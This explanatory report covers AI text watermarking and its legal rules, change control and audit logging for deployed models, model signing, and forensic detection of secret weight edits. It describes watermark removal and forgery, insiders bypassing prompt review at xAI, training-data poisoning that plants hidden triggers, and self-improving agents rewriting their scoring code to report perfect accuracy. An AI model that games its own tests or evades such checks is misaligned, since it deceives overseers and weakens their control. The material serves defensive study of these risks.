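A determined person can usually remove a text watermark. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's watermark. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, mentions easier methods, such as translating a text into English and back or passing it through an open model on a home computer.

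Forgery is the more worrying attack in a dispute. Someone who collects enough watermarked text may learn which word choices the key makes more likely and use them to forge a letter. A detector would flag the letter as probably written by the company's model.

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, studied an attacker who reads a watermark's published design before choosing how to attack it. If the pattern is hard to learn, the attacker rewords the text to erase it. If the pattern survives rewording, the attacker learns it and copies it onto other text. Every existing watermark in their comparison failed against this attacker. Their own design, KeyedLex, takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It loses about half its signal, compared with two-thirds for the best alternative, but would still be hard to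 detect in a short answer. These results come from the designers' own tests on two models.

Companies keep control of their detectors partly because the same secret key creates and detects the mark. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a watermark that people can check without holding the secret used to create it. It also ties the mark to the prompt, the model's identifier and the sampling parameters. With such a watermark, the applicant could in principle connect her copy to a particular model and prompt without asking the office for anything. However, a public detector also lets an attacker keep editing and testing a text until the mark disappears.

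### What the large companies mark now

For years, companies had a commercial reason not to watermark text. Willison (2024) quotes a report on an April 2023 survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Willison argued that watermarking would only hurt the company that did it, because cheats could switch to another model. European law has since removed much of that disadvantage by putting the same duty on every provider.

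Google moved first. According to ASCII.jp, it announced in May 2024 that it would watermark text in Gemini, and it released the text method as open source that October. Watermarking is used far more on images and video. *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*, a post on the personal blog maxrave.dev, relays Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos. Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to use Google's SynthID Detector to check images, video and audio, but not text.

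OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, so that a signal remains if the metadata is lost. Its text watermark is on by default for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models have to switch it on themselves, and a benefits office could easily overlook that step.

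Anthropic's plan to watermark text from new Claude models worldwide became public in August 2026, when Axios reported it in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models in early December, including versions available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Answers from GOV.UK Chat, which runs Claude on Amazon's platform, should therefore carry the mark if its model is on the list. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. An office that lowered the temperature for more consistent answers might unknowingly weaken the watermark.

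Neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. This protects privacy but limits what the applicant can prove. If a detector found Claude's watermark in her copy of the answer, that would show only that Claude had probably processed the text. Anyone with a Claude account could have produced the same words, so she would still need the office's record or a signed receipt to prove where they came from.

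She may not be able to run the detector anyway. Anthropic currently offers it to organisations such as regulators, journalists, researchers and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. An adviser at a European welfare charity could apply on her behalf.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, a deadline that was not extended again.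 The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for smaller companies. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

If the benefits office counts as the provider of its assistant, it can rely on the model company's watermark, but it is still responsible for making sure the assistant's output carries a watermark.

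The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) supplies the technical details that the Act leaves open. The Commission published the final text on 10 June. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the European AI Board accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that haven't signed have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

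Signatories to the Code must generally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and document files that can hold metadata. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text below the Code's threshold of 200 tokens needs no mark. A company could therefore follow the Code fully and leave the applicant's hundred-token answer unmarked, although William Fry notes that the Act itself contains no exception for length.

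The European Commission encourages signatories to record the system's name, its provider and the time in the metadata, and says they may add the model's identifier and version, but neither is required. Logging outputs is also optional, although Freshfields points out that the first draft had required it "where necessary". Under the final Code, the logging measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A provider can therefore comply with the Code without being able to explain any of its system's answers.

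Detection must be free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may limit text detectors to verified experts, including researchers and civil society organisations, until better methods exist. Anyone with access can request a signed result containing a hash of the text and the time of the test. A tribunal could use this to confirm that the adviser had tested the same message the applicant received.

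The adviser also has to know whose detector to use, since each company's key finds only its own mark. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example by routing a query to the right one or by placing a readable signpost in the content. Simply trying every detector would be risky. If ten companies each wrongly flag 1% of texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human letter is

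1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Invisible marks do not satisfy the separate duties to inform people directly. The office must make clear to the applicant that she is talking to an AI system. Organisations that use AI must also visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The text does not need a label if someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility for it. A private reply to one applicant is not a published text, but an AI-written guidance page on the office's website might be. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), organisations cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark in place of a visible label under the Commission's guidelines of 12 November. The law firm adds that a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who is accountable for it.

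### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026 as the European rules. As passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, it applies to publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems create. The disclosure requirement does not cover text, so the law would not help with the applicant's pasted answer.

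For images, California's AI Transparency Act goes further than the European Code. Where technically feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The 2025 amendments add duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

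### Provenance and surveillance

More detailed metadata makes it easier to trace a disputed file, but it can also make it easier to trace the person who made it. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, raised this objection in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which it launched in Geneva in July 2026. According to an account on Mondaq, its scenarios include a government using credentials to trace a documentary maker or a social media critic, and someone losing a job opportunity for having verified content that the government disliked. The risk increases as phones, cameras and publishing platforms adopt the technology alongside AI tools.

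The C2PA standard includes some privacy protection. It does not require a manifest to name the person who made a file. A later editor can also redact an assertion, such as a location, from an earlier manifest, and the new manifest records the redaction. OpenAI says its signals do not identify who created the content. The European Commission encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata, and to store any that are strictly necessary separately from the AI disclosure.

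These measures help people who can choose what a file reveals about them. They help much less if an employer or government requires named credentials, or treats every file without them as suspect. A recorded time or a device's certificate might also identify someone when combined with other records.

The benefits office would face this problem on a small scale. A case number in the letter's metadata would identify the applicant to everyone she sent the file to. A random identifier that only the office can match to its records would avoid this and help her prove the letter was genuine. But if she gave the letter anonymously to a journalist who published it, the office could use the identifier to find out who had complained. The office should therefore tell her that the identifier is there and let her save a copy without it.

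## How should changes to a model be authorised and logged?

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and for several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a baseball player's salary.

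xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the company did not disclose who was responsible. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how that person had such access, or why nobody noticed at first. xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not specify the checks, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have stopped the May change. xAI did publish the prompts, but within two months the public copy lacked text that the company itself blamed for another scandal.

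The change seems to have affected other subjects too. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI later attributed this to the same change. The altered prompt had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives this as a likely explanation.

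xAI had given a similar account of an incident that February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. xAI removed the instruction, but in tests that April, Grok still gave softer answers about the two men than it once had, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. A new model version or different search results could have had the same effect, and a published prompt can't show which explanation is right.

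### What a change can alter

A complete log has to cover changes to every part of the system that can affect an answer, including knowledge edits and activation steering, which are less familiar than other kinds of change. A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change to the weights that alters what a model says about one fact. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the stored weights.

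| Change | What it could do to the applicant's answer | What its log entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Give a new model a wrong answer to a question that the old one got right | Versions of the data and code, settings, random seed, test results, hash of the finished weights |
| Fine-tuning | Teach the model to imitate old refusal letters | Hash of the starting model, version of the data, who allowed its use, hash of the result |
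| Knowledge edit | Replace "can claim" with "cannot claim" for one allowance | The fact, the old and new answers, the method, the weights changed, tests on related facts |
| Activation steering | Make the model more inclined to refuse | Hash of the vector, where and how strongly it acts, which requests it affects |
| System prompt | Tell the model to keep answers short, which cuts out the exceptions | Full text before and after, and the source of any text that software inserts |
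| Retrieval index | Remove the page with the correct rule | Pages added and removed, ranking settings, hash of the new index |
| Serving software | Send the question to a smaller model or cut off a long passage | Software version, sampling settings, filters, routing rules, numerical precision |

Every entry should also record why the change was made, who requested and approved it, and when it started and stopped affecting answers. The stop time matters because a prompt that was live for three hours may leave no trace in the system an investigator sees the next day.

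Training, fine-tuning and knowledge edits all change the hash of the weights. An office that monitored only this hash would miss a steering vector, a new prompt, a rebuilt index or a change to the serving software, and would have missed both Grok incidents.

### A modification interface, step by step

A modification interface is the only route by which anyone can change the live system. Suppose an official at the benefits office wants to add a line to the system prompt: "Warn applicants that receiving another benefit may affect a claim." He has a good reason, because some people have had to repay money. But the line could also lead the assistant to tell the applicant that she is ineligible. The change would go through the interface like this:

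1. **Request.** The official submits the exact new text, his reason, the answers he expects to change and the answers he expects to stay the same.
2. **Tests.** The software installs the new prompt in a copy of the assistant that no applicant uses. It puts the same questions to the old and new versions, including questions about allowances that the line should not affect.
3. **Approval.** A second person reads the difference between the two prompts, along with every answer that changed. Her approval includes the hash of the new version, so it doesn't cover any later edit.
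4. **Signing.** Both people sign that hash with their own private keys. The serving software refuses to load a version that lacks either signature.
5. **Staged release.** The new version answers 1% of questions, then 10%, then all of them, while staff check a sample of its answers.
6. **Comparison.** Every few minutes, a separate program hashes the running configuration and compares the result with the approved hash. It raises an alarm if they differ.
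7. **Rollback.** The office keeps the previous version ready to reinstall, and logs any return to it as a new change.

The tests might well stop this change. If the old version told ten test applicants they could claim and the new version turned four of them away, the second person would see those four mistakes before a real applicant was wrongly refused.

Signing addresses the weakness at xAI, where a review process existed but someone could change the live prompt without it. If the software enforces the signing rule, an employee who can edit the prompt file still can't put the edit into service alone. xAI has not explained how the person got around its review, so outsiders can't tell whether signing would have prevented the change. If the comparison step runs every five minutes as a backup, the office would learn of a secret change within that time instead of waiting for users to complain.

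Staged release is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the office receives 5,000 questions a day, the new version answers 50 of them at the 1% stage. If the change makes 4% of answers wrong and staff check all 50, the chance that they see no wrong answer is

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance that all 50 test answers are correct is 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. An error affecting one small allowance will therefore probably get through this stage unless a test question covers it.

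Most of these steps are standard practice for ordinary software, and auditors have begun to ask AI companies for them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry body, tells auditors to confirm that a company signs its model files, keeps old versions and validates files before deployment. It also tells them to check that approvals depend on a person's role, that the company has documented what changed since the previous version, and that it can detect unauthorised changes to its configuration. The guidelines give no figures on how many companies would pass.

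An office that rents its model can run this interface only for changes to its own prompt, index, filters and tools. The supplier needs an equivalent interface for the weights and serving software, and the contract should require the supplier to announce changes before they take effect.

### Emergencies and administrators

If the assistant starts telling every applicant that she is ineligible, the office can't wait two days for tests and a second signature. One person on duty should be able to switch the assistant off or reinstall the last approved version at once, because that version has already been tested. The older version may still be wrong in other ways, for example because payment rates have risen since the office last used it, so the person on duty should check what else the rollback undoes.

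New text written in an emergency needs more care. The interface can accept it with one signature, alert a second person immediately, and remove it after 24 hours unless that person approves it. This limits how long a single person can control the assistant's answers. The log should mark the change as an emergency so that an auditor can count how often staff use the quick route. If 40 of the last 100 changes were marked as emergencies, staff are probably using that route to avoid review.

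An administrator is harder to control because he may be able to edit files on the server without opening the interface. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret or unauthorised changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review them. Engineers who work directly on training are also a risk because they handle the data and weights every day and attract less attention.

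The report recommends strict limits on access, approval by more than one person before a model goes live, logs that nobody can alter, and an independent check that the model in service matches the one that was authorised. It suggests repeating that check during operation, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. An attacker could train a corrupted model elsewhere and substitute it for the real one. Hashes and signatures detect this kind of swap well. An attacker could also replace the system prompt with one containing a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour in the model.

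The benefits office could apply this advice by separating duties:

- The people who run the server do not run the log, and the log's latest hash goes to an outside auditor.
- Nobody has permanent administrator access. A second person opens it for an hour at a time, and the log records what happened in that hour.
- Adding an approver, replacing a key or switching off the comparison program takes two signatures, like any other change.

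Two administrators working together can still defeat this arrangement, although they would have to avoid leaving a mismatch with the auditor's copy. The arrangement also takes time, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that companies resist many of their measures because they slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne judge attacks by insiders to be moderately likely, but less likely than attacks by foreign states. They base this on motives and access because nobody has good figures.

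Their report also describes an attack that no approval process can rule out, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, so the model is already corrupted when the company tests, approves and signs it. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Later hash checks would not reveal the corruption, because the hashes would still match. A record of the training data would at least help investigators trace the source once someone noticed the behaviour.

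### Connecting approvals to technical changes

Evidence about a model is spread across many places, such as test reports, approval emails and server settings files. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which model and prompt were live that day, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. The paper proposes a single chronological log of technical events and human decisions. The design has three layers, called capture, store and use.

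In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing tools report events as they happen, such as the start of fine-tuning, the end of a test or a change to the serving configuration. People record three kinds of decision in the same log. An approval authorises a step. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose, which would suit the office's emergency changes. An attestation here is a statement by a person, not a processor, such as "the licence covers this use". The entry for each decision includes its owner, the reason, the systems it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

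The store layer adds each event to a hash chain. Every entry has the same core fields:

- an event number, a time and the type of event;
- the system and the person or program that acted;
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, meaning one particular installation of the model;
- free-form details;
- the previous hash, the current hash and, optionally, a signature.

The shared identifiers matter most, because they let a reader connect an approval in March with a server change in April. An organisation can add stricter rules for risky systems, such as requiring an approval to appear in the log before any completed deployment. Companies that don't want to share their full logs can publish a signed reference to an entry with a few harmless fields, such as the model's version and hash. A benefits office could use these references to link its own log to its supplier's.

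The use layer has tools for checking the chain, filtering events, comparing versions and exporting evidence. In the applicant's case, an investigator would select all events for the assistant's deployment in the week of her question. The investigator might find that the live prompt, version 7, had a normal approval, but that someone had rebuilt the retrieval index the day before without tests, under a waiver. The investigator would still have to run the question against the old and new indexes because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, a trail shows the order of events but not which of them caused the harm.

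Their prototype is a small Python library. A developer can attach it to Hugging Face's widely used training software with a few lines of code, and managers can enter approvals through a separate command-line tool. A checking function replays the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The prototype shows that one log can hold training runs, live requests and approvals, but the researchers have not tested it with auditors, in a working organisation or on a real incident. They call the overhead modest without giving measurements, and they leave confidentiality out of the prototype.

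Some of the prototype's protections are also weaker than the full design's. Its entries have no signatures, and the approval tool asks for the decision owner's name, so an employee with access could enter a colleague's. According to the paper, replaying the chain would reveal that someone had cut the log short, but detecting the removal of the latest entries requires an outside copy of the last hash. The library records only changes that pass through the tools it is attached to. If an administrator edits the prompt directly on the server, the library records no event, so the office also needs the comparison program.

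### Signing the model's files

An approval is useful only if everyone can tell which files it covers. A model may consist of dozens of files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends that the developer list the hash of every file in a manifest and sign the whole manifest.

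To check the model, the office verifies the signature and compares the model's files with the listed hashes. This is practical even for big models because software can hash many files at once and split very large ones into portions. The signature is in a separate file, so the same method works for any model format.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the weights first, and the signature would then cover the altered version. Users should verify the signature just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. Anyone who fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights has to issue a new signature for the result and should refer back to the original.

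A signature can cover three kinds of claim. The simplest identifies the exact files. A provenance claim describes the process and data that produced them, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. In each case, the user still has to decide whether to believe the signer. CoSAI expects organisations to progress through three levels:

1. They sign each model's files.
2. They link the signatures of models derived from one another.
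3. They let software accept or reject models automatically according to signed claims, for example by refusing any model that lacks a safety test.

Someone who steals a developer's signing key can sign a corrupted model as if they were the developer. The guidance mentions the SolarWinds attack, in which signed software updates carried malicious code. One remedy is Sigstore, which issues certificates that expire soon after use, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

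NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The company says signing was easy to add, in a section of guidance that one of its employees helped to edit. The guidance has no data on how many customers check the signatures.

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it goes too far when it says that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence. If a developer signs a model that gives harmful answers, the signature helps prove that the faulty files came from that developer. The signature would clear the developer only if someone had altered the files afterwards.

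Signing would let the benefits office detect a knowledge edit made to the stored weights after approval, but not a steering vector that separate software adds in memory, because that leaves the signed files unchanged. The office should therefore include its prompt, filters and any steering vectors in the manifest and have the serving software reject anything that isn't listed.

### Models that keep learning

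All of this assumes that a model stays the same between approvals. Some models learn from live use and update their own weights, perhaps many times a day, so nobody can approve each version in advance. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* proposes a log for them called the Merkle Weight Chain:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

Here W₀ is the approved set of weights, Wₜ is the set after update t, and Bₜ is the batch of data the model learned from in that update. The sign ‖ means that the software joins the items end to end before hashing them. This is a hash chain, not a Merkle tree, despite its name. Each hash ties a version of the model to its history and to the data behind its latest change. If the company later denied that a certain batch of complaints had shaped the third version and substituted other data, the chain would no longer match.

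Like any hash chain, this one depends on a sound hash function and an outside checker who holds the genuine latest hash. The company must also have reported each update truthfully when it happened. To check a particular version, someone must have kept its weights or be able to reproduce them exactly. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from a thousand updates would take 140 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne consider such storage a major obstacle and add that companies usually can't repeat a training run exactly. The chain covers only the weights, so an office would also need to add a hash of the configuration to each link.

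A new hash shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change matters. The paper therefore also measures how each update affects the answers to a fixed set of questions. For one question, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p / q),

where p is the old probability of each possible answer and q is the new one. If an update lowers the probability of "eligible" from 92% to 80%, then

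D = 0.92 ln(0.92 / 0.80) + 0.08 ln(0.08 / 0.20) ≈ 0.055.

The software adds up these values and writes a log entry when the total since the last entry passes a threshold. It therefore writes entries more often when the model is changing quickly, and none when the model isn't changing.

This rule can miss gradual change. If the same fall from 92% to 80% happens in ten equal steps, the ten divergences add up to only about 0.006, because divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the step size. With a threshold of 0.05, the software would log the single jump but not the ten smaller steps, though the applicant would face the same risk of a wrong answer. The paper warns that the running total does not measure the distance from the approved model, so a checker should also compare each new version with W₀.

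The second half of the paper no longer assumes that the company is honest. A company that must stop and revalidate its model after a significant update has a reason to hide updates. The paper also proves that measurements of limited precision will always miss some sufficiently small changes. It concludes that logs can reduce the need to inspect the model directly but can't replace those inspections.

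### Published system prompts

A company can let outsiders track some of its changes by publishing its system prompts. Anthropic does this for its Claude chat products, with an archive that goes back to July 2024. *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* describes how the programmer Simon Willison turned the archive into a series of dated files so that GitHub's tools would highlight the differences. He then used the result to write detailed notes on what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

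Such comparisons can reveal changes to models already in use. In November 2025, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included a passage telling Claude it could insist on kindness from users who insulted it. Anthropic also added the passage to the prompts for two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Someone who noticed a change in Sonnet's manner that month could have found a likely cause without access to the model's weights.

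The text of an instruction doesn't always show why it was added. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, tell the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. A reader can guess at the problem behind this rule, but only an internal log entry would show the reason for it, the tests and who approved it.

A published prompt may also be incomplete, as xAI's was in July 2025, when Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompt and suspected a line instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed different text, including an instruction not to fear offending politically correct people, and none of that text was in the published history. Willison had therefore used the public record to identify a plausible but apparently wrong cause. Willison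 concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand and urged it to publish them automatically whenever it deployed them.

Days later, xAI did use the repository to publish a correction instructing the newly released Grok 4 to reason independently of Musk's stated views. But in April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He evidently no longer counted xAI, perhaps because of its publishing record or because he didn't consider it a major company.

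Changes can go unseen even in a complete and current prompt if software fills in part of it at run time. One of the Grok files on GitHub was a template, with placeholders that a program replaces with values before the model reads it. Many of these values are harmless. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date even when he accessed it through OpenAI's programming interface and supplied his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text. Another user extracted what appeared to be the rest of this text, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be, but Willison could not confirm it.

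A placeholder can also carry instructions. Suppose the benefits office publishes a prompt that ends with "Follow the current policy notes", and the software inserts the notes from a database. If someone changes the notes from "Explain the appeal process" to "Treat unclear claims as ineligible", the published template and its hash stay the same. The office should therefore log the template, the inserted values and a hash of the full prompt the model received. If the values include personal details, the office can publish the rules for filling the placeholders and keep the values in its encrypted store.

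Asking a model for its system prompt is a useful but unreliable check. Willison got the same text several times from ChatGPT's study mode and reasonably believed it was the real prompt. But when someone else obtained a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, Willison couldn't rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

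Some AI agents now propose changes themselves. A self-improving agent repeatedly rewrites its harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory. It tests each new version and keeps it if the score improves. The harness can also include the code that calculates and records the score, so the agent may raise its score by changing that code instead of improving its work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of two lines of code, hidden among many useful edits, that replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

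Researchers tested whether AI models could find harmful edits in changes to self-improving systems. They took real changes from three of these systems and used a language model to insert harmful edits at known places. For each harmful edit, they also created a harmless one at the same place with the same apparent purpose, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the inserted code's style.

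When shown a particular edit and asked whether it was tampering, the best AI auditor, Claude Opus 5, was right about 90% of the time. Finding tampering without that help was harder. The most thorough auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 87% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Luna found 75% and wrongly flagged 6%, at about 3% of the cost. Even the strongest auditors often failed to identify which rule an edit had broken, so a person would still have to work out what was wrong.

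The researchers then had Luna examine published records from five AI systems. It reported tampering in all five, in 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes depending on the system. In the two systems with the longest runs, some suspicious edits from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds.

These rates are uncertain because they depend on Luna's judgement, and the researchers manually checked only a sample of its findings. False alarms build up when a change contains many edits. If Luna wrongly flags each harmless edit 6.3% of the time and a change contains ten, the chance of at least one false alarm is

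1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%,

assuming that the errors are independent. The true chance may be lower, since the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits do not. The auditor also misses some real cases, which pushes the estimate the other way.

If the benefits office used a self-improving agent, it could have an AI auditor screen every proposed change and pass suspicious ones to a person. The agent should not have permission to edit its own tests, log or approval rules. Otherwise it could weaken the test for wrong refusals, pass that test, and send the second person a report that shows no problems.

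## Can an unrecorded change be found by examining the model?

Suppose the office's log lists no changes in the month before the applicant asked her question, but her adviser suspects that someone altered the model. An administrator could have edited the weights on the server while the comparison program was off. An investigator would then have to look for traces in the model itself. What he can find depends on whether he has a trusted earlier copy, only the changed weights, or only the model's answers. These methods can't detect most configuration changes, because those changes leave the weights as they were.

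### Comparing weights with an earlier copy

With an approved copy, the investigator can hash both versions to find out whether they differ, then subtract one set of weights from the other to find out where. A knowledge edit made with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a well-known method from 2022, leaves a distinctive difference. ROME changes a single matrix, W, in one of the model's middle layers, and treats it as a lookup table. The matrix takes a key k, a list of numbers representing the subject of the question, and returns a value Wk, which carries what the model knows about that subject. In simplified form, the edit that replaces this value with a new one, v, is

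W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The term v − Wk is the correction to the output for the key k. The rest of the expression applies all of that correction when the input is k and none of it when the input is at right angles to k.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The old value Wk is (1, 0), so the correction is (−1, 2), and kᵀk is 1. The difference W′ − W has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying W′ by (1, 0) gives (0, 2), so the chosen key now returns the new value. Multiplying W′ by (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). Both rows of the difference are multiples of (1, 0), so the difference has rank one.

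The edit also changes the outputs for inputs that partly overlap with the key. The input (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0, 2). If the keys for two allowances overlap, an edit to one will affect answers about the other. ROME's full formula uses statistics on other inputs to limit these side effects, but the investigator should still test related allowances.

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights usually changes them in many directions, so a rank-one difference in a single matrix strongly suggests an edit. The difference doesn't show who made the edit or why, since a technician correcting an outdated payment rate would leave the same kind of trace. The office can undo the edit by reinstalling the approved file.

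### Comparing activations

If the supplier has legitimately retrained the model since the approved version, nearly every weight will differ, and an unrecorded edit will be hard to find by subtracting one version's weights from the other's. The investigator can instead run the same texts through both versions and compare their activations.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave a trace in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could find this trace by averaging the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added the average difference back to the model as a steering vector, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. If someone had secretly trained the office's model on old refusal letters, the same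 procedure might make it answer a question about cooking with a refusal letter.

This trace is strong partly because of how researchers build their test models. They often fine-tune on thousands of very similar documents, and the model overfits to what those documents share. The trace weakened when Minder, Dumas and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, which a careful attacker could also do.

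A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, gives a more detailed comparison. It breaks activations down into features, as attribution graphs do, but it learns one set of features for both models. Each feature i has a single strength fᵢ and two direction vectors, one for each model:

old activations ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

new activations ≈ Σ fᵢd′ᵢ

If the two vectors for a feature are about the same length, both models use the feature. If dᵢ is close to zero and d′ᵢ is long, the feature appears to exist only in the new model. If a feature for "refuse when another benefit is mentioned" showed this pattern, the investigator would have something specific to test.

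Some features that look new are artefacts of the training method. The usual method penalises vector length to keep the number of active features small. The crosscoder can reduce this penalty by shrinking a weakly shared feature's vector to zero in one model. It can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found both errors when they compared the base and chat versions of a small Google model. They reduced the errors by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising length. Before relying on a supposedly new feature, the investigator should look for it directly in the old model's activations.

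### Checking a list of suspect facts

An investigator without an earlier copy of the model can't compare versions, but if he can list the facts someone may have edited, he can look for signs of editing in how the model answers questions about each one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Edited models often gave the new answer with unusually high probability.

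The researchers used four editing methods. ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to selected weights, while MEND and MALMEN train a second network to predict the change. For each fact, they recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They then trained a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. A classifier trained on the unedited models scored 46–50%.

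| Editing method | F1 score across two models and two sets of facts |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
| MEND | 54–81% |

To train such a classifier, the investigator needs examples of known edits, which he can make himself in a public version of the same model. A classifier trained on ROME edits to the original GPT2-XL scored 95% on a fine-tuned version of it, compared with 96.6% on the original. Scores sometimes fell sharply when the classifier was tested on a different kind of fact from those it was trained on, to as low as 7% with MALMEN. All the tests assumed that the investigator knew which editing method the attacker had used.

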